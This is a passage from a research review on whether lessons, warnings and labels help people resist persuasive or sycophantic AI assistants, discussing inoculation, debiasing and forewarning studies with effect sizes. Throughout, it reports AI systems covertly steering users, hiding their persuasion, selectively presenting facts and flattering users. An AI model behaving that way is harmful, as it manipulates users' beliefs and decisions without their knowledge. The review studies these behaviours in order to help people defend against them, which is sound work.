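Deliberate steering may be too rare to provide much practice. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers assigned 1,422 people to an assistant that would argue for or against a universal basic income. Over eight weeks, fewer than half had a conversation in which it did so, and the average was 1.2 such conversations per person. Someone who took a lesson beforehand could easily have gone weeks before needing it. Accidental framing shifts, like those in summaries, are probably much more common, but a user who misses one will rarely find out.

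Studies of AI as a fact-checking aid give little reason to expect people to learn the skill by using AI. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people judged true and false information over four weeks, sometimes with an AI's help. The AI corrected their mistakes during the conversations, but when they then judged new items without help, their accuracy fell from week to week.

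*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) compared a chatbot, links and a fixed text as ways of correcting false claims in three countries. The chatbot improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones the most at first. A week later, when people judged claims without help, it had lost some of that advantage in two of the countries. In India, the decline was about as large for claims the chatbot had never discussed as for those it had. The effect declined more for more interactive corrections, perhaps because people relied on the chatbot instead of thinking for themselves.

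*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that a reflective conversation with an AI made people more intellectually humble, with an effect of 0.41 that had not faded after 14 days. Humility might make someone readier to question an answer, but to spot a framing shift they would still need to know what to look for.

### Whether repeated warnings lose their effect

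The other possibility is habituation, in which people stop noticing a warning after seeing it often. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) presents this as a possible effect of the standard disclaimers on AI answers. It also raises the possibility that some users take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the answer more.

Warnings about particular answers can also become very frequent. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) studied 45 people who used ChatGPT or Claude for at least an hour a day. A browser extension had a second AI check every reply for problems such as overconfidence and flattery. The extension only recorded problems in the first week, and in the second it showed a warning below each reply that had one.

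In the second week, the extension flagged problems in 44% of replies, or about 34 replies per person, and rated 91% of those problems low-risk. Nearly all participants said they had become more aware of possible harms from AI, but how they used it did not clearly change.

Elangovan and colleagues made their warnings specific and unobtrusive because earlier research on privacy and security had found that people pay less attention to repeated or vague warnings. Their study may still underestimate habituation, because participants saw warnings for only one week and could earn up to $40 for rating them, which gave them a good reason to keep reading. Other tests of live warnings are even shorter. Participants in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which marked manipulative tactics during a chat, sent only seven to ten messages.

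People will probably habituate less to a booster that arrives every few weeks with a new example than to a notice that appears several times a day. A booster could also be a practice question, which makes people use the lesson again. Maertens and colleagues call for research on repeated boosters, since they gave participants only one in their experiments.

### Delayed tests of training against AI persuasion

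Follow-ups are rare in research on AI persuasion, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). The results for training are mostly short-term too. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people completed two tasks with an AI, had a lesson on sycophancy or did a control activity, and then completed two more tasks with an AI. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) had 274 people either play the part of a language model in training or do a control activity, then compared the two groups' knowledge of AI and trust in it. The main result in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* concerns conversations in which people received a warning, and doesn't show whether they would remember it in a later conversation.

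*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) included a delayed test, but only two days after a school workshop, and it lists retention among the questions for future work. None of these four studies shows that training still protects people from a persuasive AI a month later. Longer follow-ups are possible, because the training study PERIL followed up after two weeks and again after four and a half, and the ElectionBot study has a second wave.

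AI persuasion also fades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a follow-up with 2,782 people 5 to 10 months after an AI or a human had tried to change their attitudes. The AI's effect was still detectable, but only about 14% of it remained. This is reassuring for opinions, which people can change back, but less so for decisions made soon after the conversation, such as signing a contract. The best time for a booster may therefore be just before an important decision.

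## Whether training carries over to techniques that were not taught

A user who remembers a lesson perfectly may still meet a framing shift from the assistant that looks nothing like the lesson's example. Transfer means applying a lesson to topics, techniques or settings that it did not include. A claim that training "transfers" can mean very different things, because one study may change only the topic between training and testing while another changes almost everything.

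Suppose someone learns about one-sided selection from a written example, in which an assistant summarises a mechanic's report and leaves out the rust. Later they ask an assistant about a flat they want to rent. The new case could differ from the lesson in four ways:

| What is different | What the user might encounter |
|---|---|
| The topic | The assistant summarises the tenancy agreement and leaves out the fee for moving out early. |
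| The technique | The user asks whether this tenancy has such a fee, and the assistant explains how these fees usually work. |
| The medium | A voice assistant reads the summary aloud while the user is driving, so they can't reread it or open the agreement. |
| The opponent | Users have complained about missing fees, and the developers have retuned the assistant. It now mentions the fee, but in the middle of a reassuring paragraph. |

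A real case may combine several of these. Most experiments change only the topic.

### The same technique on a new topic

Cook and colleagues used the tobacco industry as an example to teach people about a misleading tactic, then tested them on climate change. In the first experiment, with 714 Americans, the lesson explained how the industry had staged a fake debate to make scientists look divided. Participants then read a mock news article that gave equal space to climate scientists and contrarians, and estimated how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming.

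| What people read | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| No lesson and no article | 68.9% |
| The article | 63.5% |
| The tobacco lesson, then the article | 70.0% |
| A text saying that 97% agree, then the article | 86.1% |
| The text and the lesson, then the article | 83.9% |

The lesson raised the estimate by 6.5 points compared with the article alone (d ≈ 0.26), enough to cancel the article's effect. It also lowered trust in the contrarian scientists while hardly changing trust in climate scientists, so it didn't just make people cynical about science.

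This experiment comes close to testing inoculation against a framing shift, because giving opposing sides equal space can make a settled question look open even when every quote is accurate. But people who read the correct figure did far better than those who got only the lesson, and adding the lesson to the figure did not improve the result. Someone who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar subject usually has no such figure.

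The second experiment, with 392 Americans, tested a lesson on fake experts that used a cigarette advert in which 20,679 physicians endorsed Lucky Strike. Participants read about a petition against the climate consensus with more than 31,000 signatories, over 99% of whom had no expertise in climate science. The petition lowered the average estimate of scientific agreement from 54.5% to 44.5%, but people who had taken the lesson first gave an average estimate of 51.6%. The benefit (d of about 0.24) was not statistically significant across the whole sample and was concentrated among strong supporters of free markets, whom the petition had swayed most.

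The tobacco example was also more similar to the climate one than it looks. Cook and colleagues chose the advert partly because its thousands of doctors resembled the petition's thousands of signatories, and the lesson ended by comparing the tobacco tactic with similar ones used about climate change. Readers therefore had a good idea where to expect the tactic. A user who learns about one-sided selection from a car report gets no such hint that a tenancy summary might have the same fault.

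*Countering Antisemitic Manipulation Online* describes two much larger randomised studies from 2026, with 2,394 and 3,698 American adults. It comes from PERIL, a research lab on polarisation and extremism at American University. Some people watched a short video that used an antisemitic claim to explain a manipulation technique, and others watched nothing. Everyone then judged a new post that used the same technique on a subject unrelated to antisemitism. The table shows how many recognised the technique, with an approximate effect size (d) converted from the percentages.

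| Technique taught | Claim used in the video | No video | Video | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactured doubt | The Holocaust was exaggerated or invented | 43% | 72% | 0.68 |
| Scapegoating | Jews secretly control the media, government or economy | 43% | 73% | 0.70 |
| False causation | Jews are behind demographic change through immigration | 23% | 58% | 0.84 |
| Collective blame | All Jews are responsible for what Israel's government does | 66% | 87% | 0.68 |

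In PERIL, viewers of the false causation video gained the most, scoring 35 percentage points higher than people who had watched nothing. PERIL still calls false causation the hardest technique to teach, presumably because these viewers ended with a lower score than viewers of the other videos.

In the first study, on manufactured doubt, 72% of viewers recognised the technique after about two weeks, compared with 58% of people who had not watched the video. After four and a half weeks, 75% of viewers and 63% of non-viewers recognised it (d ≈ 0.31). The gap had more than halved since the initial test because non-viewers had improved by 20 points, while viewers had got no worse. The non-viewers may have improved because repeated tests gave them practice or because less attentive participants dropped out. By then, 57% of viewers could no longer recall the video, but they still outperformed non-viewers.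 This doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence that remembering a lesson helps its effect last, since someone can forget a video and still remember what scapegoating is.

The first study also compared a human presenter with an AI avatar labelled as AI-generated. Viewers liked and trusted the avatar noticeably less but learned just as much from it. The shortest AI video, at about 20 seconds, also taught the technique well, but its effect faded sooner.

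The video on collective blame raised recognition by 21 points but also made the claim it warned against seem slightly more credible. PERIL found the same in a retest of the video and in a test of a slightly altered script. People can evidently get better at recognising a technique and still find the claim it carries more believable, so measuring only recognition can miss this harm.

All these figures come from the project's own four-and-a-half-week study and its companion, as summarised in a findings brief that includes neither the test posts nor margins of error. PERIL also makes and promotes the videos. The brief mentions a stricter check, in which viewers did not simply call everything manipulative, but gives no false-alarm rate. The studies support the conclusion that people who learn a technique from one hateful claim can recognise it on another subject, which is narrower than the skill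 that "protects against all forms of hate" described in PERIL's *Prebunking Against Online Hate*. The brief reports no test of whether people who had learned about scapegoating got better at recognising manufactured doubt.

### New objections and neighbouring beliefs

Earlier inoculation researchers asked a similar question about arguments, namely whether answering some objections to a belief also protects it against others. In McGuire's single session, answers alone did not protect beliefs against other objections. In a 2010 meta-analysis of inoculation experiments, Banas and Rains found that lessons protected people whether the later attack used the objections they had read or different ones.

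Protection can also spread to related beliefs. In *Examining the “Blanket of Protection” Conferred by Inoculation* (2016), Parker, Rains and Ivanov randomly assigned 118 people to an inoculation message on one topic or to a control group. They then attacked everyone's attitudes on three related topics that the message had not covered. On two of the three, inoculated people changed their attitudes less than the control group did, apparently because they produced more counterarguments.

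At least one study, however, found that protection did not carry over. Tech4Humanity Lab (2023) describes work by Thomas Zerback's team on astroturfing, in which fake accounts create the appearance of wide public support. The team found that lessons protected people against astroturfing comments only when they covered the exact arguments used in those comments.

These studies are mildly encouraging, but we can't conclude much from them about AI answers. When people already hold a belief, the reasons they find for it can help them resist objections the lesson never mentioned. Someone who asks an assistant which flat to rent may have no belief to defend, so to be protected against a technique they haven't studied, they would have to recognise it.

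### Forms of a bias that the lesson left out

Training against cognitive biases tests this more directly. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already thinks, takes several forms. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) taught people about three of these forms and tested them on six.

The lesson was a computer game lasting about an hour, in which the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes decisions that are prone to bias. After each level, experts explain the biases. The player then sees how biased their own decisions were and works through practice problems with immediate feedback.

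Immediately after the game, confirmation bias had fallen by a d of 0.78 on the three forms it taught and 0.79 on the three it left out. Eight weeks later, the reductions were 0.24 for the taught forms and 0.65 for the untaught ones. That difference is surprising, and it was not significant once the researchers allowed for starting scores. The larger problem is that everyone in the experiment received some training, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from taking similar tests three times.

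The experiment also had some participants watch a 30-minute video about the same biases instead of playing the game. The viewers ended up better than the players at recognising the biases and telling them apart, with average scores of 69 and 59 out of 100 (both groups had started at about 35), but the players' own bias fell much more (d = 1.68 compared with 0.69). In a second experiment on three other biases, the video did almost as well as the game, so an hour of practice doesn't always have such an advantage. Still, testing whether users can name an assistant's tactics could make the less protective of two lessons look better.

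### From a game to a business decision

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether the same game would affect a decision that students did not connect with it. One of the game's exercises concerns a cake that turned out well after the baker switched to margarine, honey and brown flour. The player learns to test whether the honey was responsible by leaving it out and keeping the other substitutions, instead of baking another cake with honey.

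The test looked very different from the training. In a regular class, business students in Paris received an unannounced case about a motor-racing team on a cold day. They had to decide whether to race, which would earn good money if the engine held out. One graph of engine failures at different temperatures seemed inconclusive. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, showed the races without failures. Students had to compare the two to see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold.

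Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had (d of roughly 0.33). *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally reported this as a 29% reduction, but the journal's current abstract gives 19%, which matches the two percentages. Those who had played did so an average of 18 days earlier, and students who had played more than six weeks earlier did not do significantly worse than those who had played 11 days earlier.

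Students chose their own training sessions, so the comparison was not randomised, and the trained group scored somewhat higher on a test of reflective thinking. But the gap was wider when Sellier and colleagues compared only students who trained within three days before or after the case. Of those who had already trained, 48.0% made the wrong choice, against 72.7% of those who had not. If better decision-makers had signed up earlier, the gap should have narrowed. This is good evidence that training can carry over to a new subject and a new kind of problem, although more than half of the trained students in the full sample still made the wrong choice.

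The case partly resembles a one-sided summary, because the first graph is misleading on its own. But the students could also see the second graph. If an assistant selected only the failures, the user would have to realise that they also needed to see the successes.

In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) used the racing case as a lesson in a 40-minute session for master's students and more than half of the national risk analysts in one European country. Both groups showed less confirmation bias afterwards, both on questions about national risks such as floods and terrorism and on unrelated questions. The team compared scores before and after the session but had no untrained group, so practice may again explain part of the change.

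Tests as demanding as the one in Paris are rare. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, looked for studies that measured lasting effects or observed people's behaviour in realistic conditions without telling them what the test was for. Only one of the 12 studies they accepted had tested transfer in this way. They concluded that there was not enough evidence that such training substantially helps people make better decisions in real life.

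### Training against framing

Little of this research covers framing. Of the 17 experiments in the 12 studies, ten dealt with confirmation bias and only one with framing, in the sense of the same facts put in different words. Among the inoculation studies, the closest to framing are the false-balance experiment and the video on decontextualisation, which improved discrimination only slightly.

Professional knowledge doesn't seem to protect people from framing. Morewedge and colleagues cite research in which doctors, like patients, changed their preferred treatment depending on whether they read survival rates or death rates. They also cite a study in which philosophers trained in logic were as inconsistent as other academics when judging similar moral dilemmas.

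The doctors surely knew how to convert one rate into the other, and probably didn't because nothing prompted them to. A lesson that only explains framing would therefore tell many people something they already know. To be useful, a lesson would also have to make restating the figures a habit.

### An opponent that adapts

In all of these experiments, the test materials stayed the same whatever people had learned, but a persuader can change tactics once its old ones stop working. In the book-shopping study, for example, someone who had learned to look for flat descriptions would have found very few once the models were instructed to hide their persuasion.

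This could happen without anyone trying to defeat the lesson. Suppose trained users give low ratings to replies with noticeably flat descriptions, and developers use those ratings to tune the model. The flat descriptions would disappear, but the model might still favour the same products in ways users didn't notice.

Even then, the lesson might have done some good. Shoppers chose sponsored books less often when the models hid their persuasion than when it was open. If trained users force an assistant to give up its most effective tactics, it may become less persuasive even though it is harder to catch. This would also benefit people who never took the lesson.

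### One general question or a list of tactics

A list of tactics will always be incomplete, which is a reason to teach a general question such as "Did this answer my question?" A user could apply it to a deflection, an overly general reply or a substituted question without knowing what each tactic is called. The names are also the hardest part to learn, even for the trained annotators of presidential interviews.

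A general question should also work better against a model that adapts its tactics. A model can steer the user without flat descriptions or gushing praise, but if the user checks whether each reply answers their question, it is much harder for the model to satisfy them without answering it. The results of the bias game are consistent with this. The game taught strategies such as looking for evidence against one's own idea, and players improved on forms of the bias that it had never mentioned.

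But the game took an hour and included feedback, so its success doesn't show that one sentence of advice would work. Morewedge and colleagues cite several reviews in which people failed to apply their training to unfamiliar problems because they did not recognise the underlying structure. Korteling and colleagues note that abstract knowledge about biases is not enough to reduce them. A vivid example of a named tactic at least gives people something to recognise. A general question doesn't require them to recognise anything, but they have to remember to ask it, even when a reply seems satisfactory.

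The accuracy prompt, which is also a general question, has had modest effects by itself, but it helped people judge emotional headlines when researchers combined it with a video that taught a technique. This suggests that a question and a named technique may work best together.

Some evidence also favours specific lessons. In the meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, lessons about particular content raised credibility and people's willingness to share more than technique lessons did. This only weakly supports teaching a list of tactics, because a lesson about particular content often gives people the right answer, which a list of tactics does not.

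The most serious objection is that users can't detect one-sided selection by asking "Did this answer my question?" A summary of the tenancy agreement that leaves out the fee still answers a request for a summary. The user needs a second question, such as "What could be missing that would change my decision?" Broader questions cover more cases but give less guidance. At the extreme, "Could this be misleading?" applies to every reply, and the sensible answer is nearly always yes, so asking it would mostly make users more suspicious.

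An experiment could settle much of this by teaching one group a list of tactics, teaching a second group these two questions, and giving a third group an unrelated lesson. The first two lessons would need the same length, number of practice items and feedback, because otherwise one might work better only because it included more practice. Everyone would then judge a mix of sound answers, answers that used the listed tactics, and answers that used tactics not on the list.

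If general questions transfer further than a list of tactics, the group that learned the questions should do better on unlisted tactics without flagging more of the sound answers, even if the group that learned the list does better on listed ones. Researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2. If the two groups did equally well on unlisted tactics, the list would be the better lesson for anyone whose assistant mostly uses the tactics on it.

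## Warnings and lessons given before talking to a persuasive AI

Users who learn a list of tactics or a general question to ask still have to examine every reply. A warning before the conversation requires less effort, because users only need to know that the assistant may be trying to persuade them. Researchers have tested several such warnings, and one longer lesson, on people who then talked to a persuasive AI.

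### Knowing that someone wants to persuade you

The reason to expect a warning to help comes from persuasion knowledge theory, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994 to describe how consumers cope with attempts to persuade them. Its central idea is that people resist more once they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. A shopper who hears "That coat really suits you" from a friend takes it as an opinion, but gives it less weight if it comes from a shop worker on commission. The shopper doesn't need to know anything about coats or spot a technique in the sentence.

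Wood and Quinn's synthesis of forewarning experiments broadly fits the theory, since people who had been warned generally resisted the later appeal. But warning people about an AI assistant is harder than warning them about a shop worker, because the assistant has no obvious commission and usually isn't trying to sell or argue for anything. The warning has to tell users about a motive they wouldn't otherwise suspect, and they have to remember it while reading answers that look helpful.

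A speaker's intent to persuade is also a poor guide to whether their claims are true. A salesperson who wants to sell a coat may be right that it suits the shopper, and someone who discounts everything a motivated speaker says will sometimes discount good advice.

### A short warning before a political conversation

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Reed Orchinik and David Rand gave people a warning of a few sentences. It explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they can have motives besides accuracy, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. It ended by saying that models may present information selectively, "emphasizing one side of an issue". The warning included no examples or practice.

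Participants rated their views, had at least three exchanges with a model that tried to change those views, and then rated them again. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The model argued against each person's starting position, or for a randomly chosen side if the person started near the middle of the scale.

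The warning reduced belief shift, the change in people's stated views from before to after the conversation, by 48.1% (plausible range 36.8% to 59.5%). Unwarned people moved an average of 8.42 points on a scale from 0 to 100, so this would be a reduction of about 4 points. However, when Orchinik and Rand pooled the effect directly in points, the reduction was only 2.06 points (0.73 to 3.40). The two methods weight the experiments differently, and the estimate in points probably leans towards the housing experiment, which was larger and more precise. The effect was 1.81 points in that experiment and 3.23 in the second. Either way, warned people typically ended up only a few points closer to their original views.

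The 8.42 points are also an imperfect measure of persuasion, as Orchinik and Rand acknowledge. The model usually argued against people's first answers, and someone who happens to give an extreme answer once will often give a milder one the next time, even without hearing an argument. The comparison between warned and unwarned people doesn't have this problem, because both groups would drift in the same way.

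In the second experiment, some people also learned which answer the model would push them towards. This added almost nothing to the effect, which was 3.50 points, against 3.23 for the general warning alone. Perhaps the extra information was redundant, since the model's first reply makes clear which answer it is arguing for.

The warning did not significantly reduce general trust in AI, which fell by 0.83 points on a 100-point scale. The data rule out a fall of more than about 2.4 points. But every participant talked to a model instructed to persuade them, with no balanced model for comparison, so someone who resisted everything would have got a perfect score. Orchinik and Rand suggest testing whether the warning also weakens persuasion for good ends.

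People who have just read a warning may also report less change because they don't want to look gullible. The housing experiment asked participants to choose which charity should receive $100, which makes such underreporting slightly harder, but Orchinik and Rand averaged that choice with four ordinary ratings.

### Resistance to accurate corrections

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested a case in which the persuader is right. Their 2,144 American participants all held at least one of six misconceptions about economics, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Over three rounds, ChatGPT tried to persuade each person of the consensus view among academic economists. Its instructions were to be as persuasive as possible without making anything up.

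Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no message. Another quarter read an even-handed notice that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts and are not the final authority on contested issues. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political side they opposed. Half of these participants also saw facts about the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

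Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no message, and by 0.86 points among those who read the strongest message, which is 28% less (plausible range 16% to 40%). The milder partisan message reduced persuasion by 23%. Without a message, 34.4% of people gave up their misconception completely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strongest message. About one in eight readers of that message therefore kept a misconception they would otherwise have given up.

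The partisan messages worked equally well on people who said they knew a lot about the topic and people who said they knew little. Their effect also depended little on whether the misconception was one that the person's own party tends to hold. DiGiuseppe and Robison also had a language model compare the transcripts. People who had read the strongest message wrote more and argued more, but they were no more dismissive. McGuire would have expected this of well-prepared believers, although the belief these people were defending was wrong.

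All the statements in these messages were true, but Democrats read only about conservative material in the training data and Republicans only about progressive material. Each message was therefore selective in a way that users need to watch for in an assistant's answers. A company or a politician could use the same method to turn people against an accurate chatbot.

The even-handed notice had no detectable effect on persuasion. This is hard to reconcile with the result for Orchinik and Rand's general warning, which also named no side. Their warning described motives and manipulation, while the even-handed notice presented bias as a flaw that developers try to correct. Persuasion knowledge theory would predict that the notice has no effect, because a flaw does not imply an intent to persuade. If the wording explains the difference, the usual reminder that an AI can make mistakes will do little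 to protect people from an AI set up to persuade them. But the experiments also differed in their topics and models, and in whether the AI was defending a consensus, so the wording may not be the reason.

Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust in AI, whereas the strongest partisan message reduced it slightly (d = −0.10). That message also made people less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again (d = −0.20). This reluctance could matter more in the long run, because people who avoid such conversations also miss the corrections.

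### Playing a language model in training

*Train Yourself as an LLM* tested a longer lesson, a game of about 15 minutes called LLMimic. The player plays a language model going through three stages of training. They first predict the next word, then imitate good answers to questions, and finally choose between two acceptable replies and learn which one earns the higher reward. The last stage is meant to show why an assistant's answers can drift towards what people like to hear.

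The game also teaches players about persuasion. They see examples of manipulation, produce persuasive messages about losing weight, and learn how models use emotional appeals and personal details. This part resembles active inoculation, so any benefit from the game may not come from understanding how models work. The control group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

Each of the 274 participants then talked to one of three AI agents. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children, the second tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, and the third helped them book a hotel and promoted certain hotels as "Featured". Fan, Ge and colleagues, who designed the game, recorded compliance, meaning whether people paid or chose a promoted hotel.

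The game lowered the odds of compliance by 42% (p = .045). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 42% drop in odds means a smaller drop in the share of people who comply. In the control group, 32.4% of people paid the agent that had no cause, so the odds were about 0.48. A 42% reduction would lower the odds to 0.28, which means about 22% of people would pay. The plausible range for the reduction is 1% to 66%, so the true effect could be large or close to zero.

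Compliance fell in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal, where it is hard to call the drop a benefit. People lose nothing if they think an appeal over and decide not to give, but the game has led them to a worse decision if they would have been glad to help and refuse because an AI asked. Fan and colleagues accept that the game seems to build a general resistance to requests, whether manipulative or legitimate.

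More encouragingly, they also report that among people who agreed to pay, players of the game gave more to charity than the control group did ($72 against $63) and less to the agent without a cause ($43 against $61). However, these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the game may have changed who refused. Participants also knew that the money was imaginary, although the researchers asked them to behave as if the payments were real.

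If the game reduced compliance, it isn't clear how. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, so it can't explain the difference between them. Players rated their own knowledge of AI more highly than the control group did, but people with higher ratings were not significantly less likely to comply. This fits the weak link between knowledge of AI and resistance to politically biased models, and is a reason not to judge such a lesson by how much people feel they have learned.

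### Labels on assistants that flatter

Users had an opponent in the political experiments, whereas a sycophantic assistant takes their side, which they may have less reason to resist. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how such assistants affect the way people handle conflicts with others. The Decoder reports that 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person after talking to a non-sycophantic AI, compared with 50% after talking to a sycophantic one.

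The sycophantic replies were one-sided as well as flattering, and hardly mentioned the other person's point of view. That omission would have been an obvious answer for a user who asked, "What could be missing that would change my decision?"

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether labels would help. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that treated whatever they had done as reasonable and justified. A quarter saw no label. The others saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation, in one of three versions:

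- The basic banner identified the chatbot as an AI.
- The sycophancy banner added that it might agree with users and validate them even when they were wrong.
- The strongest banner added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

The basic banner had no detectable effect. The other two made people trust the chatbot somewhat less and see it as less objective, with effects between 0.11 and 0.18. But people who saw them still felt about as sure that they had been in the right and were about as willing to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such labels may give a false sense of protection.

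Their data support a more cautious conclusion. The team had decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth caring about, and that they would call a label ineffective only if the data ruled out an effect that large. The sycophancy banner reduced people's sense of being in the right by 0.08 (plausible range up to 0.19) and raised their willingness to make amends by 0.06 (up to 0.17). Both results are inconclusive by the team's rule. The strongest banner clearly failed to make people more willing to repair the relationship, but its effect on their sense of being right (0.09, up to 0.20) is also uncertain. The gap between how people saw the chatbot and how much it influenced them may therefore be smaller than the title suggests.

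Still, the labels did not help much, and Ibrahim and colleagues offer three possible reasons. People may respond to feeling understood and cared for, and none of the labels changed those feelings. They may believe that chatbots flatter other people but not them. A label may also make people feel that they understand the system and so can safely rely on it. The team cites earlier marketing research in which flattery still affected people who recognised it as insincere. If that also holds for AI, helping users notice flattery won't be enough to protect them from it.

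Users may also fail to notice sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that confirmation bias can hide it, since people seldom question a reply that supports what they already think. A preprint by Rathje and colleagues, described in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, refers to people's "blindness to sycophantic AI".

Some users notice that the chatbot is agreeing with them and welcome it. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often went to ChatGPT for affirmation. A label warning these people that the chatbot will agree with them only confirms that it offers what they want.

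### Why a warning may not correct for selected facts

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model to study how conversations with a sycophantic chatbot can make people confident of outlandish beliefs. An ideal Bayesian is an imaginary reasoner who adjusts their beliefs perfectly in response to evidence. According to the LessWrong post *The AI remembers you but the governance audit doesn't*, even such a reasoner can come to believe something false when they know the chatbot might be sycophantic and it tells them only true things.

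A simpler example shows why a warning can fall short. Suppose a user has quarrelled with a friend and thinks each of them is equally likely to have been right. If the user was right, 60% of the relevant facts favour the user, and if the friend was right, only 40% do. The assistant mentions ten true facts, all chosen because they favour the user.

Someone who assumes that the assistant mentions facts at random should multiply the odds of being right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for each favourable fact. After ten of them, they will be 98% sure that they were right. Now suppose that a warning persuades the user that the assistant picks a flattering fact half of the time. Each favourable fact should then change the odds by

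$$\frac{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.8}{0.7} \approx 1.14$$

After ten facts, this user will be 79% sure. The warning has helped, but the user should still be only 50% sure, because this assistant would have found ten favourable facts whoever was right. The sycophancy banner had the same weakness, since users read only that the chatbot "may" agree with them. A careful person would also become suspicious after so many favourable facts in a row and discount them further, but they would have to keep track, even though each fact looks like a fair point on its own.

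*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which an ordinary model used measurably sycophantic language but still, on average, drew people away from their initial leanings. Their choices became more alike, and more accurate where there was a correct answer. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this effect. For decisions like these, a warning that led people to ignore the assistant could leave them worse off than the flattery did.

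### Labels that name the author

Telling people that an AI wrote something seems to have even less effect than warning them about flattery. The basic banner is one example. The Decoder reports that in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, labelling the source of the advice made no difference to sycophancy's effects, and making the replies sound more like a machine didn't help either. *Train Yourself as an LLM* cites a 2025 paper by Gallegos and colleagues titled *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*.

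Persuasion knowledge theory offers a simple explanation, which is that the label "An AI wrote this" identifies an author but not a motive. Many readers also use AI every day and have no reason to think worse of an argument because a machine wrote it. An authorship label may serve other purposes, such as honesty, but it shouldn't count as training against persuasion.

Fan and colleagues also cite Williams-Ceci and colleagues' (2026) work on biased AI writing as evidence that AI content can still influence people who know it may be biased. Warnings are especially hard to apply to writing assistants. Suppose someone is drafting a letter about a planned cycle lane, and the assistant keeps suggesting sentences in favour of it. Each suggestion the writer accepts becomes part of their own argument. By the end, they may not be able to tell which reasons were theirs, and there is no separate speaker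 whose motives they could question.

### Why the results differ

One warning halved belief shift and another had no reliable effect, but these results look more alike on a common scale. In this table, a positive d means people resisted the AI more.

| Preparation | What the AI did | Outcome | d | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning, housing experiment (Orchinik and Rand) | Argued against most users' views | Political attitudes | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.24 |
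| Even-handed notice (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Corrected a misconception | Belief in the misconception | 0.02 | −0.10 to 0.13 |
| Strongest partisan message (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Corrected a misconception | Belief in the misconception | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| LLMimic (*Train Yourself as an LLM*) | Asked for money or promoted a hotel | Compliance | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |
| Sycophancy banner (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Agreed with the user | Sense of being in the right | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 |

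The figures for the housing experiment and LLMimic are approximate conversions from other statistics. The housing figure is probably a little too high because it measures the effect relative to the variation left after accounting for people's starting attitudes.

All five ranges overlap to some extent, so chance could account for part of the disagreement. The effects also look different as shares of what the AI achieved. In politics, the AI moved people only slightly, so a small effect was enough to halve the shift. The drop from 75% to 50% in apologies would correspond to a d of about 0.6, and against an influence of that size, 0.08 is very little. (The apologies and the ratings are different measures, so this is only a rough comparison.)

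Whether users welcome the message could explain the remaining difference. In the political experiments, people mostly heard arguments against their own views, and they probably already had some objections. A warning gives them a reason to use those objections, as people did in the transcripts from the economics experiment. Someone whose chatbot assures them that they behaved well would have to argue against themselves. The book shoppers in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues also fit this pattern. They had no reason to oppose a book that seemed to suit them, and a warning with "Sponsored" labels barely changed their choices.

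Whether people can see the persuader's intent seems to explain less. The labels shown to shoppers made the intent explicit but had little effect, and telling people which side a political model was on added nothing to a general warning. But intent and opposition usually occur together, because arguing with users makes a model's intent plain. If a model seemed to agree with users while nudging them towards a different view, they would have no obvious opponent or aim to discount.

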